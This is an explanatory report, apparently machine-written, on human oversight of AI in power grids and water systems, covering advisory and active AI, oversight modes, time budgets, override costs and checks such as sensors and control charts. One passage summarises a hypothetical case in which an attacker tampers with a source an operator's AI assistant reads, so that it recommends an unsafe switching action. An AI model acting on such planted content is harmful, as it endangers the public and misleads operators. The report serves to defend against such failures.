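# Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure: catching errors and keeping emergency skills current

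## What human oversight of AI means in critical infrastructure

Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately supervise an AI system and can notice its errors and act on them. Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as electricity, water and transport, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Many of the people who oversee AI in these systems work in control rooms, where operators supervised machines long before they had AI. The older automation follows rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can read. AI here means software that derives its behaviour from data, so nobody wrote the rule behind a given output, and often nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

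### Inside a control room

In a town's water supply, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a storage tank. A small industrial computer at the pumping station, called the controller, reads that level and starts a pump when it drops below a set value. The controller also sends its readings to a supervisory system, which collects data from many such sites and displays it on screens in the control room. An operator there watches the screens, answers alarms, and can start a pump or change the set value from the desk. Operators work in shifts because the town needs water at night too.

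The utility, or owner, is the company that owns or runs the plant. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computers. An error in OT can flood a street or black out a district. The scale of operations varies widely. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for example, must balance supply and demand in real time across about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

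Engineers commonly sort OT into layers using the Purdue Model, which numbers the layers from the physical equipment up to the company's business networks. The examples of AI in the table come from official guidance on AI in OT. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, wrote it with seven partner bodies, including the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Britain, Canada and Germany. The NSA, another partner, announced its release on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

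| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps, switches | Mainly a source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | A compact model that spots an anomaly, balances load or holds a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the systems behind them | A model that picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
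| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives and systems that support the whole site | Predictions of which machine will need maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide systems | Language models and agents that work on business processes and on data exported from the plant |

The level matters for oversight largely because it affects how much time an operator has to respond. When a model at level 2 raises an alert, an operator can check a second gauge before acting. A model inside a level 1 controller may act before anyone looks at a screen.

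### Advisory and active AI

Advisory AI forecasts, warns or recommends, while a person or conventional automation acts. Active AI changes settings or operates equipment itself. In the water example, a model that predicts tomorrow's demand and recommends filling the tank overnight is advisory, and a model that starts the pumps is active.

With advisory AI, the operator's own decision is, in principle, the check. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this kind of AI "passive" and suggest that utilities put its recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. Active AI can act before an operator makes a decision, and the agencies warn that problems may escalate before operators become aware of them. The owner therefore has to build in a check, such as a safety threshold or an independent sensor reading that brings a person into the decision. The owner also needs a way to run the process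 without the AI, by conventional automation or by hand.

Some arrangements fall between advising and operating. For example, a demand forecast may go straight into scheduling software that acts on it. The AI is still advisory because it operates nothing itself, but no person checks the forecast unless the utility has arranged for someone to do so.

The terms "predictive model", "large language model" and "agent" describe a technique, not how much authority the AI has. A predictive model takes in measurements and returns a number or a category, such as the load at six o'clock or the probability that a transformer will fail this month. Its errors are comparatively easy to count, because events eventually show whether it was right. A miss is a real fault that the model doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a flag when there is no fault. Both can become more frequent through drift, a gradual loss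 of accuracy as conditions move away from the model's training data. A new pump or an unusually hot summer can cause drift.

A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to requests in ordinary language. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An LLM can also produce fluent but false statements. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. An agent is software that uses LLMs and can act on its own, for example by querying a database or changing a setting. Whether an agent is advisory or active depends on the permissions the utility gives it, which someone can change within hours.

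The agencies describe predictive models as typical of levels 0 to 3 and language models as typical of the business levels above. That division is no longer clear-cut. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an alarm tool for grid control rooms, part of a project called eGridGPT, that runs an AI model on the premises. The tool is meant to guide operators in real time, which would bring a language model into the control room, although still in an advisory role.

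### How far AI is in use

Utilities use AI widely for forecasting, inspection and maintenance, and much less for operating equipment in real time. ERCOT's August 2025 paper distinguishes what had been built from what its engineers hoped for. ERCOT had built two forecasting tools, one for the charge left in the batteries on the Texas grid and one for the demand of large consumers that can vary their consumption. Both update hourly and cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of seven models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Staff consult the forecasts in an analysis tool, so this is a fairly pure example of advisory AI.

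A second kind of tool, for detecting faulty prices in the electricity market, was still in development. The existing method relied on fixed rules, and some errors had gone unnoticed for more than six months. Like AI, people and simple rules miss errors. The use closest to the operator's job, language models that would read grid data and recommend actions in an emergency, was only a proposal. Those actions would include load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. ERCOT said adoption was slow partly because the models are hard to interpret. It also acknowledged that few of its staff were prepared to develop and use machine-learning tools, since it had hired them for their knowledge of power systems.

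*Understanding AI Adoption in the Power Industry* (Lee and Hernandez-Mejia, 2026) reports on interviews with two American utilities in August 2025. One had used machine learning for decades, in forecasting and analytics, and the other since 2018. Both had since given employees generative AI for tasks such as answering questions about plant documents. At one of the two, over 60% of staff described themselves as AI beginners, which is worrying if they are to judge when the AI is wrong. AI use is further along in drone inspection, where software examines images of poles and insulators for cracks and decay. The Californian utility PG&E alone carried out more than 300,000 such inspections in 2024. The presentation's headline figure of 40% "AI penetration" in operations and maintenance comes from an analysis of research publications and does not measure AI use in plants.

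Industry surveys produce larger numbers but should carry less weight. T&D World reported that every utility in a Deloitte survey was piloting or deploying traditional AI, and 68% were piloting or deploying generative AI, but these figures count a pilot in the billing department the same as a model in the control room. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, in which 96% called AI a strategic focus, while 42% placed their companies in the exploratory or early stages. S&P Global (2026) found wide adoption with mixed results among utilities and oil and gas firms. Verdantix's *Market Insight* is the most relevant to oversight because it describes adoption by type of use, as accelerating in forecasting and planning but limited in real-time autonomous control.

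Grid operators in several countries already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. Isolating a fault means cutting a damaged section off from the rest of the grid, and if the software does the switching, it is active AI. RAND's researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a power grid. As they raised the number of grid operators with AI, overall performance began to slip because the operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. This result comes from a working paper and hasn't been shown on a real grid, but it suggests that the people who have to cope with an AI's decisions may not work for the company that installed it.

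More ambitious systems are planned. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes AI tools that the US Department of Energy is funding to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In the North Sea, the oil company Aker BP plans to start production at its Yggdrasil field in 2027, with three platforms controlled from a room onshore, two of them normally uncrewed. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, a supplier to the project, wrote in POWER Magazine that AI there should give planners and operators alerts and recommendations, and that full autonomy is a long-term aim. Suppliers have an incentive to describe the prospects favorably, so his caution about autonomy is perhaps the more informative part of his account.

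In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit still limit wider use of AI. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This makes oversight harder, because operators are poorly placed to correct a system if they cannot find out what it did.

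Little of this evidence includes operators' own views. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) is an exception, a questionnaire study of 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators reported that volatile generation requires more active balancing work, and they regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need, and earlier experience with too many tools and outdated systems made them more hesitant. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and the questions concerned automation in general. Still, the answers suggest that operators' doubts come from more than a dislike of machines.

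### The two claims for keeping people involved

Few in the industry argue for removing people. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission grid operators, asked the European Commission for mechanisms to guarantee that AI supports human operators and does not displace oversight. In the joint guidance of December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC give two reasons for human oversight. It helps to detect and correct errors or anomalies in the AI's performance, and it "also maintains human training, which is critical in an emergency."

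The sentence cites no study for either claim, and the second is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same document. In their advice on educating staff, the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause personnel to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Elsewhere, they say operators may miss safety-critical information if the AI does. Regulators have begun to share the concern. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI, citing the risk in a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

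The two positions are compatible only if operators who oversee an AI do different daily work from operators who rely on it. Readers of the guidance largely have to work out that difference for themselves.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had argued against both claims more than forty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She started from the observation that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator then mainly has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

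Bainbridge called monitoring an automated system an impossible task. The owner installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so no one can verify it step by step in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the owner brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that judgement is.

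Human attention also limits oversight. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited monitoring experiments to argue that even a motivated person cannot watch a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, now distinguish automation complacency, which is checking a machine less often than its real error rate warrants, from automation bias, which is acting on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary.

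Her argument about taking over begins with manual skill. An experienced operator who moves a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, which is now called skill decay. A formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may therefore have become a novice, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own clumsy corrections. He also takes over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

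Knowledge also fades without practice, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need a current picture of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. Researchers call the resulting slow or wrong action the out-of-the-loop problem.

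Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once operated plants manually, a background later generations would lack. She therefore saw what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. That includes refresher training, which is practice or testing after the initial course to slow or reverse skill decay.

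*The ironies of human factors* (2025) still starts from her list. However, her paper is a short argument based on a handful of studies, and the machines she had in mind followed explicit rules. The monitoring problem looks worse with AI, since there may be no readable rule to check the output against. The takeover problem depends more on how the AI is used. An operator who receives an AI forecast and then runs the plant as before still practises most of the job, and mainly loses practice at forecasting. With active AI, the operator may stop practising control altogether.

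Bainbridge also noted an exception that supports the second claim. When alarms are frequent enough, operators get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work. So oversight might well keep people trained, if they sometimes run the process rather than only watch a screen.

The two claims can also fail independently. An operator who spots every bad forecast may be unable to run the plant by hand, and one with excellent manual skills may approve a faulty recommendation without checking it. A utility can test the first claim with a seeded fault, an artificial error inserted to see whether the operator notices it. To test the second, it has to take the AI away and see how well the operator manages without it. The following sections therefore cover the claims separately, starting with error detection.

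## Deciding what a person should approve, watch or leave to the machine

A utility that installs AI has to decide a person's role in each task the AI performs. In a town's water supply, one software package might forecast demand, start pumps and close a valve on a water main. The operator could reasonably approve every valve closure, watch the pumps and never look at individual forecasts.

### The possible arrangements

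The strictest arrangement is approval before action, in which the AI proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. Under supervision with power to stop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. Under review afterwards, engineers check days or weeks of the AI's work and change the system if they find errors. A utility may also let the AI act without anyone involved at the time, usually because the action is too fast for people or too trivial.

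In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose four modes of oversight for infrastructure that uses embodied AI, meaning AI in machines that act physically, such as drones and inspection robots.

| Arrangement | Their term | Where they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Human-in-the-loop | Restoring service or reconfiguring a network, where a mistake could do major harm |
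| Supervision with power to stop | Human-on-the-loop | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| No human role in the moment | Fully AI-automated | Balancing load within milliseconds, or stopping an electrical failure from spreading |
| People set goals and limits beforehand | Human-in-command | Crises and disaster recovery |

Under human-in-command, people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the AI must refer a matter to them. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve this mode for large failures and similar emergencies, when someone has to answer politically and legally for the trade-offs. But people must set limits for the other modes too, so in practice human-in-command is a layer on top of them. Sharma and Pursiainen allow for this, since they expect utilities to run several modes at once and switch between them.

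The scheme does not include review afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes it as "systemic oversight", with the example of a designer who watches for drift across many tasks and eventually retrains the model. Such a reviewer can find errors that no operator would spot, such as a demand forecast that is 2% too low every Monday but looks fine on any given one. However, the reviewer finds the error only after it has had its effect.

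Sharma and Pursiainen based their assignments on earlier literature and technical standards and ran no experiments, so a utility should treat the assignments as a starting point. For example, their choice of supervision for predictive maintenance seems odd. If the AI recommends replacing a pump bearing next month, a person has plenty of time to approve the job, so there is little reason to let the AI go ahead first.

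### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it, how much time there is, and whether a person can know better than the AI.

Whether an action is reversible depends more on whether its harm can be undone than on whether the control can be switched back. An operator can reopen a valve within a minute, but if the sudden closure sent a pressure wave that burst the water main, reopening the valve will not repair the pipe.

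When deciding which actions need a person's approval, it is easy to overlook whether that person can know better than the AI. An operator may know facts that the AI has no access to, such as that a repair crew is working on a line or that a gauge has been unreliable since Tuesday. If the operator sees only the readings that the AI sees, and the AI interprets them better, approval adds little but delay.

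Time is a sensible first consideration, because a person may have too little of it to play any role. If there is enough time and the operator knows something the AI doesn't, the choice between approval and supervision can depend on how severe and reversible the consequences are. If an action is dangerous, irreversible and too fast for a person, the utility should ask whether to use AI for it at all. Conventional protection, whose rules engineers can read and test, already does many of these jobs.

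CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They cite safety and latency, since an AI system may respond too slowly for the strict timing of some processes.

Sharma and Pursiainen accept fully automated AI for balancing a grid within milliseconds only if the system's design and safeguards ensure safety. They cite an international technical report that covers putting non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Despite the apparent conflict, their position is compatible with the preceding advice if the AI adjusts the load only within limits that a conventional controller enforces.

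The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions, but they leave open whether a model may advise the person who does. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, illustrate the risk of such advice with a hypothetical case. An attacker tampers with a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator, who is short of time and tired of alarms, accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure, so the content of the decision comes from the model even though a person formally made it.

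Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to roll back changes and approval by a person. In their scenario the approval step fails, so protection would have to come mainly from the limits on what the assistant can reach and change.

### The time budget

A person can prevent harm only if four steps together take less time than the harm does:

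detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time until harm

Detection ends when the operator notices that something is wrong, and diagnosis ends when the operator knows what it is. Action includes the time the equipment needs to respond. The figures in the next two examples are illustrative, and a utility would have to use its own.

A transmission line that carries too much current heats up gradually. The metal expands and the line sags until it comes too close to a tree or protection equipment disconnects it. Suppose the operator has 15 minutes. Noticing the alarm takes one minute, finding the cause takes four, and choosing a remedy and clearing it with a neighbouring control room takes three. A power station then needs five minutes to change its output. That makes 13 minutes, so a person can handle the overload with two minutes left. An AI that diagnosed the problem in seconds could save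 most of the four minutes, and the operator could use that time to check its proposal.

A frequency collapse is much faster. The frequency of an alternating-current grid stays steady only while generation matches demand, so it starts to fall if a large power station suddenly disconnects. In a bad case, it can fall within seconds to the level at which other generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. An operator with five seconds to act would spend most of that time reading the alarm. Grids therefore use automatic relays that disconnect some customers when the frequency drops below a set value. People choose that value beforehand and examine the event afterwards, but they have no useful role during it.

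A time budget can easily be too optimistic. It should start when the problem begins, which may be well before the alarm sounds. The estimates should also assume a slow response, such as that of a single operator at four in the morning with other alarms to answer. With active AI, detection includes realising that the AI is causing the problem. CISA and ASD's ACSC give no times in their guidance, so each utility has to measure or estimate its own.

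The number of decisions matters as well. If an AI sends 30 recommendations an hour and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 90 minutes, so the operator will approve some unread. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that put psychologists and computer scientists under similar time pressure. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading is very different from grid control, but in both, the time available limits how many decisions a person can check.

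A utility also has to decide what the AI does if the operator does not respond in time. Having the AI wait is safe only where doing nothing is safe. If the AI goes ahead, the operator just has a few minutes to veto the action, which is supervision even if the procedure calls it approval.

### When a person makes the result worse

Even with enough time, people sometimes override an AI that was right, so oversight can do harm as well as good. Whether it adds safety depends on how often people wrongly override the AI and how often they accept its errors.

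Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets one wrong. The operator catches 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of its correct outputs. On average, the operator removes 0.8 errors but adds about five by overriding 0.5% of the 999 correct outputs. This leaves more errors than the AI would make alone.

Oversight can still pay if the mistakes differ in cost. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of errors the operator catches and w the share of correct outputs the operator wrongly overrides. If a missed error costs M and a wrong override costs W, oversight reduces the expected cost when

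e × c × M > (1 − e) × w × W

With the figures above, M must be more than about six times W. This assumes that an operator who catches an error also puts it right, and it leaves out the cost of the operator's time. The break-even ratio changes a great deal with the inputs:

| AI errors per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors removed | Wrong overrides added | Missed error must cost more than |
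|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 5 | 6.2 times a wrong override |
| 10 | 80% | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 0.6 times |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.5% | 0.08 | 5 | 62 times |
| 1 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.4 | 5 | 12.5 times |
| 1 | 80% | 0.1% | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 times |

As the AI makes fewer errors, having a person check every output becomes harder to justify, unless that person also overrides fewer correct outputs. In the last row of the table, cutting wrong overrides from 0.5% to 0.1% lowers the required ratio from 6.2 to 1.2. A utility might achieve this by asking operators to check a second gauge before they override the AI. The catch rate in the table doesn't vary with the AI's error rate, which probably overstates the value of human checking when the AI is reliable, since people tend to check a reliable machine less often.

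A utility has to run the test separately for each type of decision. If the operator of the town's water supply wrongly stops the AI from starting a pump, the tank runs a little low and the pump starts later. If the operator misses a faulty command that overfills the tank, a street may flood. The second mistake could easily do a hundred times as much harm as the first, so oversight is worthwhile. But if the AI recommends disconnecting a district to save the rest of the grid, wrongly refusing could do as much harm as wrongly agreeing, or more, and an operator with the error rates in the first row would do more harm than good. The utility needs measured catch and override rates to run this test.

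### Experiments with people and AI together

The largest body of evidence on whether people improve an AI's results comes from meta-analyses, which pool many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments that tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

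Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23). Combining them improved performance when the person was better alone (g = 0.46) and reduced it when the AI was (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as with advisory AI in a control room.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, while people with the AI were right 69% of the time. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI again 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results.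 If it holds, the most important thing to establish before adding an approval step is whether a person can know better than the AI.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, does not seem to have changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work, but the result agrees with the one they had reached by hand, which is reassuring.

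Few of these experiments resemble a control room, and most scored performance by measures such as average accuracy, which count a disastrous miss the same as a trivial one. A human-AI combination that scores worse on average could still be safer if the person prevents the few errors that matter most. The meta-analyses therefore do not show that a utility should remove its operators, but they do show that it cannot assume a person and an AI together will do better than one of them alone, especially when the AI is the more accurate of the two.

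Dividing a task between a person and an AI looks more promising than having the person repeat the AI's work. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. By 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to establish a benefit.

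One way to divide the work is by the AI's uncertainty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the AI gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The system goes ahead if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. On certain tasks, people restricted to the set chose more accurately. An operator would see only the doubtful cases, which would also take less time. But an AI can be confidently wrong, for example after drift, and the operator would then never see the case.

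### How much of a task to hand over

A utility can also limit AI to part of a task. Human-factors researchers distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. For example, a model that reports an overheating pump has done the analysis, while one that also recommends switching to another pump has chosen the action too. Both are advisory AI, but the second leaves the operator less to work out.

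In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors found that higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened performance when the automation failed and people had to take over. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. On a scale from −1 to 1, the degree of automation correlated at 0.51 with routine performance and at −0.34 with performance after a failure.

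The trade-off was sharpest when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Crossing that boundary had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure, but this figure comes from only two experiments. The proposed explanation was that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies tested anyone other than students, and that these four gave little support for the trade-off. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The operators used a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation. They were no worse at handling a failure at higher degrees,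 and their awareness of the situation improved on one measure.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the procedure system kept working. A working support system may well help with a broken valve, but this does not show what happens when the support system breaks. They also noted that each condition had only eight crews, and that the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did rise with automation.

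The objection about students and the reply to it are both fair, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is among experienced operators. It is safer for a utility to let operators choose the action wherever they would have to take over if the AI failed. This reduces routine performance somewhat, and it may turn out to be unnecessary.

### What an overseer needs

An approval button doesn't help if the person overseeing the system cannot use it well. Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and propose four conditions that a person must meet for oversight to be effective.

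**Causal power** means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A person lacks this power if the stop button does not work or if colleagues routinely ignore their overrides. In a control room, an operator who can stop the AI but cannot run the pumps without it has only limited causal power.

**Epistemic access** means knowing what the system is doing, what might go wrong, and which action would help. This knowledge only has to be good enough for the task.

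**Self-control** means being able to decide on an action and follow through. Fatigue and intoxication undermine it, but a utility can also undermine it by assigning a monotonous job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders.

**Fitting intentions** means the person wants to reduce the risk. An operator may start with the right intentions and lose them if managers criticise every override that delays production.

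The four conditions help show why an arrangement cannot work. An operator with ten seconds to approve a complicated switching plan has the causal power to reject it but lacks epistemic access, and more training would not fix that. The conditions are less useful for predicting how well an arrangement will work. An operator could meet all four and still miss a fifth of the AI's errors, so a utility also needs the cost test.

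### The objection that overseers only take the blame

Some critics think human oversight often serves mainly to protect the organisation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

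Ben Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight and makes a related criticism, summarised by Sterz and colleagues. He argues that there is little evidence that people can reliably do the oversight these policies require, so the requirement may lend legitimacy to flawed systems. He would require an institution to show that people can oversee a system before it relies on them to do so.

Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so, a concern that applies to control rooms. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", but this does not specify which humans. After an accident, the log will show who pressed "approve", but it may not show that the operator had 40 other recommendations waiting.

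Sterz and colleagues reply to part of this criticism. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. An overseer without causal power could not have prevented the harm, and one without epistemic access could not have known how, so blaming either is a mistake. Lacking either condition also makes the oversight ineffective. On this view, the critics have a strong case against nominal oversight, but not against overseers who meet the conditions.

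An experiment on overseeing drones in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives this some support. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. Overseers may therefore recognise when their role is nominal. But the finding is about how participants saw themselves, and a philosophical argument about who deserves blame may not persuade an investigator or an employer.

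Before the AI goes into service, a utility can reduce the problem by recording who is responsible for each type of decision and what time, information and authority that person has. If the operator cannot meet the four conditions, responsibility should rest with the engineers and managers who set the AI's limits and chose to run it without an effective check.

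## Giving operators the means to see that the AI is wrong

Operators can rarely tell from an AI's output alone when it is wrong. A bad forecast of tomorrow's water demand looks the same on screen as a good one. To notice the error, an operator needs something to compare the forecast with, such as a second gauge, a rough calculation or a record of earlier forecasts. The utility has to provide these aids, and the right ones depend on how the AI is likely to fail.

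### How errors show on the plant

| Error | What an operator might see | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Forecasts that miss in the same direction, by a little more each month | Control chart; comparison of forecasts with outcomes |
| Input outside the training range | An odd output, or a normal-looking one in abnormal conditions | Out-of-range flag; physical model |
| Faulty sensor | A reading that stays flat, jumps or contradicts its neighbours | Alternative sensor; physical model |
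| Invented statement | Nothing, until somebody acts on it | The original document or drawing |
| Conflict between several parties' AI | Settings that swing back and forth, or two screens that disagree | Logs from both systems; limits on the size of each change |

Drift is hard to notice partly because operators adapt to it. If the demand forecasts are slightly low every evening, operators may get used to starting an extra pump at six. The plant then runs normally even though the model is getting worse.

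An input outside the training range can do damage much faster. A demand model trained on ten mild winters still produces a forecast for a night of −20 °C, when pipes burst and people leave their taps running, but nothing in its data supports that forecast. RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in natural disasters and other emergencies that its training data represents poorly. Operators also have the least attention to spare for checking the AI during these emergencies.

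An AI model may work perfectly and still be wrong because a faulty sensor gave it a false reading. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, describes research on AI in drilling by the institute NORCE. Rodica Mihai, a senior researcher at NORCE, warns that bad sensor data can become harder to detect once automated systems take over decisions. One likely reason is that the driller no longer works with the raw readings.

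Mihai also notes that AI systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently because they use different data and models. On a water network, one company's AI might lower the pressure to reduce leaks while another's speeds up the pumps to keep a tank full. As each system reacts to the other, the pressure swings. Both systems could have passed their own tests, so neither supplier would find a fault.

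A language model might invent a valve that isn't on the drawings or a step that isn't in the procedure. Control rooms have had little exposure to such errors so far. In 2024, NREL, a US national laboratory, described its eGridGPT assistant as the first research effort to apply generative AI in a grid control room. The best protection is probably to link each statement to its source passage, so that the operator can read it before acting.

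### Checks that do not depend on the AI

The simplest check is a safe operating limit, which a conventional controller enforces whatever the AI recommends. If the water level in the town's supply tank must stay between two and five metres, the controller blocks any command that would take it outside that range. This stops gross errors without any judgement from the operator, but it doesn't stop errors within the range, such as keeping the level at two and a half metres when the fire service needs four. A utility can also limit how fast a setting may change, which gives people more time to notice a mistake.

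CISA and ASD's ACSC expect that more experienced utilities may move from fixed limits to anomaly detection, in which software looks for unusual patterns. This can catch subtler faults, but it replaces a rule that anyone can read with another system that can be wrong. It seems sensible to keep the fixed limits in place as well.

An alternative sensor gives the operator a second reading of the same equipment. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs against vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. If the AI reports that a pump is healthy but its casing is too hot to touch, the operator should trust the heat over the report. The second sensor should share as little as possible with the first, since two gauges on one faulty power supply can give the same wrong reading. When two sensors disagree, the operator knows that something is wrong but may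 need a third to find out which reading is wrong.

A physical model predicts what the plant should do from the laws of physics. For a water tank, the calculation fits on the back of an envelope:

rise in level per hour = (inflow − outflow) ÷ surface area

Suppose a tank has a surface area of 500 square metres, the pumps deliver 300 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 200. The level rises by 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 metres an hour, so the last metre takes five hours to fill. If the AI predicts that it will fill in two hours, the town's consumption would have to fall to 50 cubic metres an hour to leave the necessary surplus of 250. The operator can reject the prediction without knowing how the AI arrived at it. However, a physical model like this one often uses the same flow meters as the AI, and it cannot account for a leak that nobody has measured.

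### Charting the AI's outputs

These checks are poor at detecting slow drift because each compares one output with one reference. A control chart tracks a series of outputs and signals when they depart from their usual pattern. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest this kind of monitoring for an AI that predicts equipment downtime and recommends maintenance.

Suppose that such an AI makes one prediction a day. While engineers know that it is working well, its predictions average 40 hours of downtime, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 4 hours. The classic design, called a Shewhart chart, places limits three standard deviations on either side of the average:

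40 − 3 × 4 = 28 hours and 40 + 3 × 4 = 52 hours

A prediction outside the limits prompts an investigation. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance.

Suppose drift raises the average by one standard deviation, to 44 hours. The upper limit is then only two standard deviations away, and each reading has about a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.0228, or about 44 readings. At one prediction a day, the AI would be wrong for about six weeks before a reading crossed a limit.

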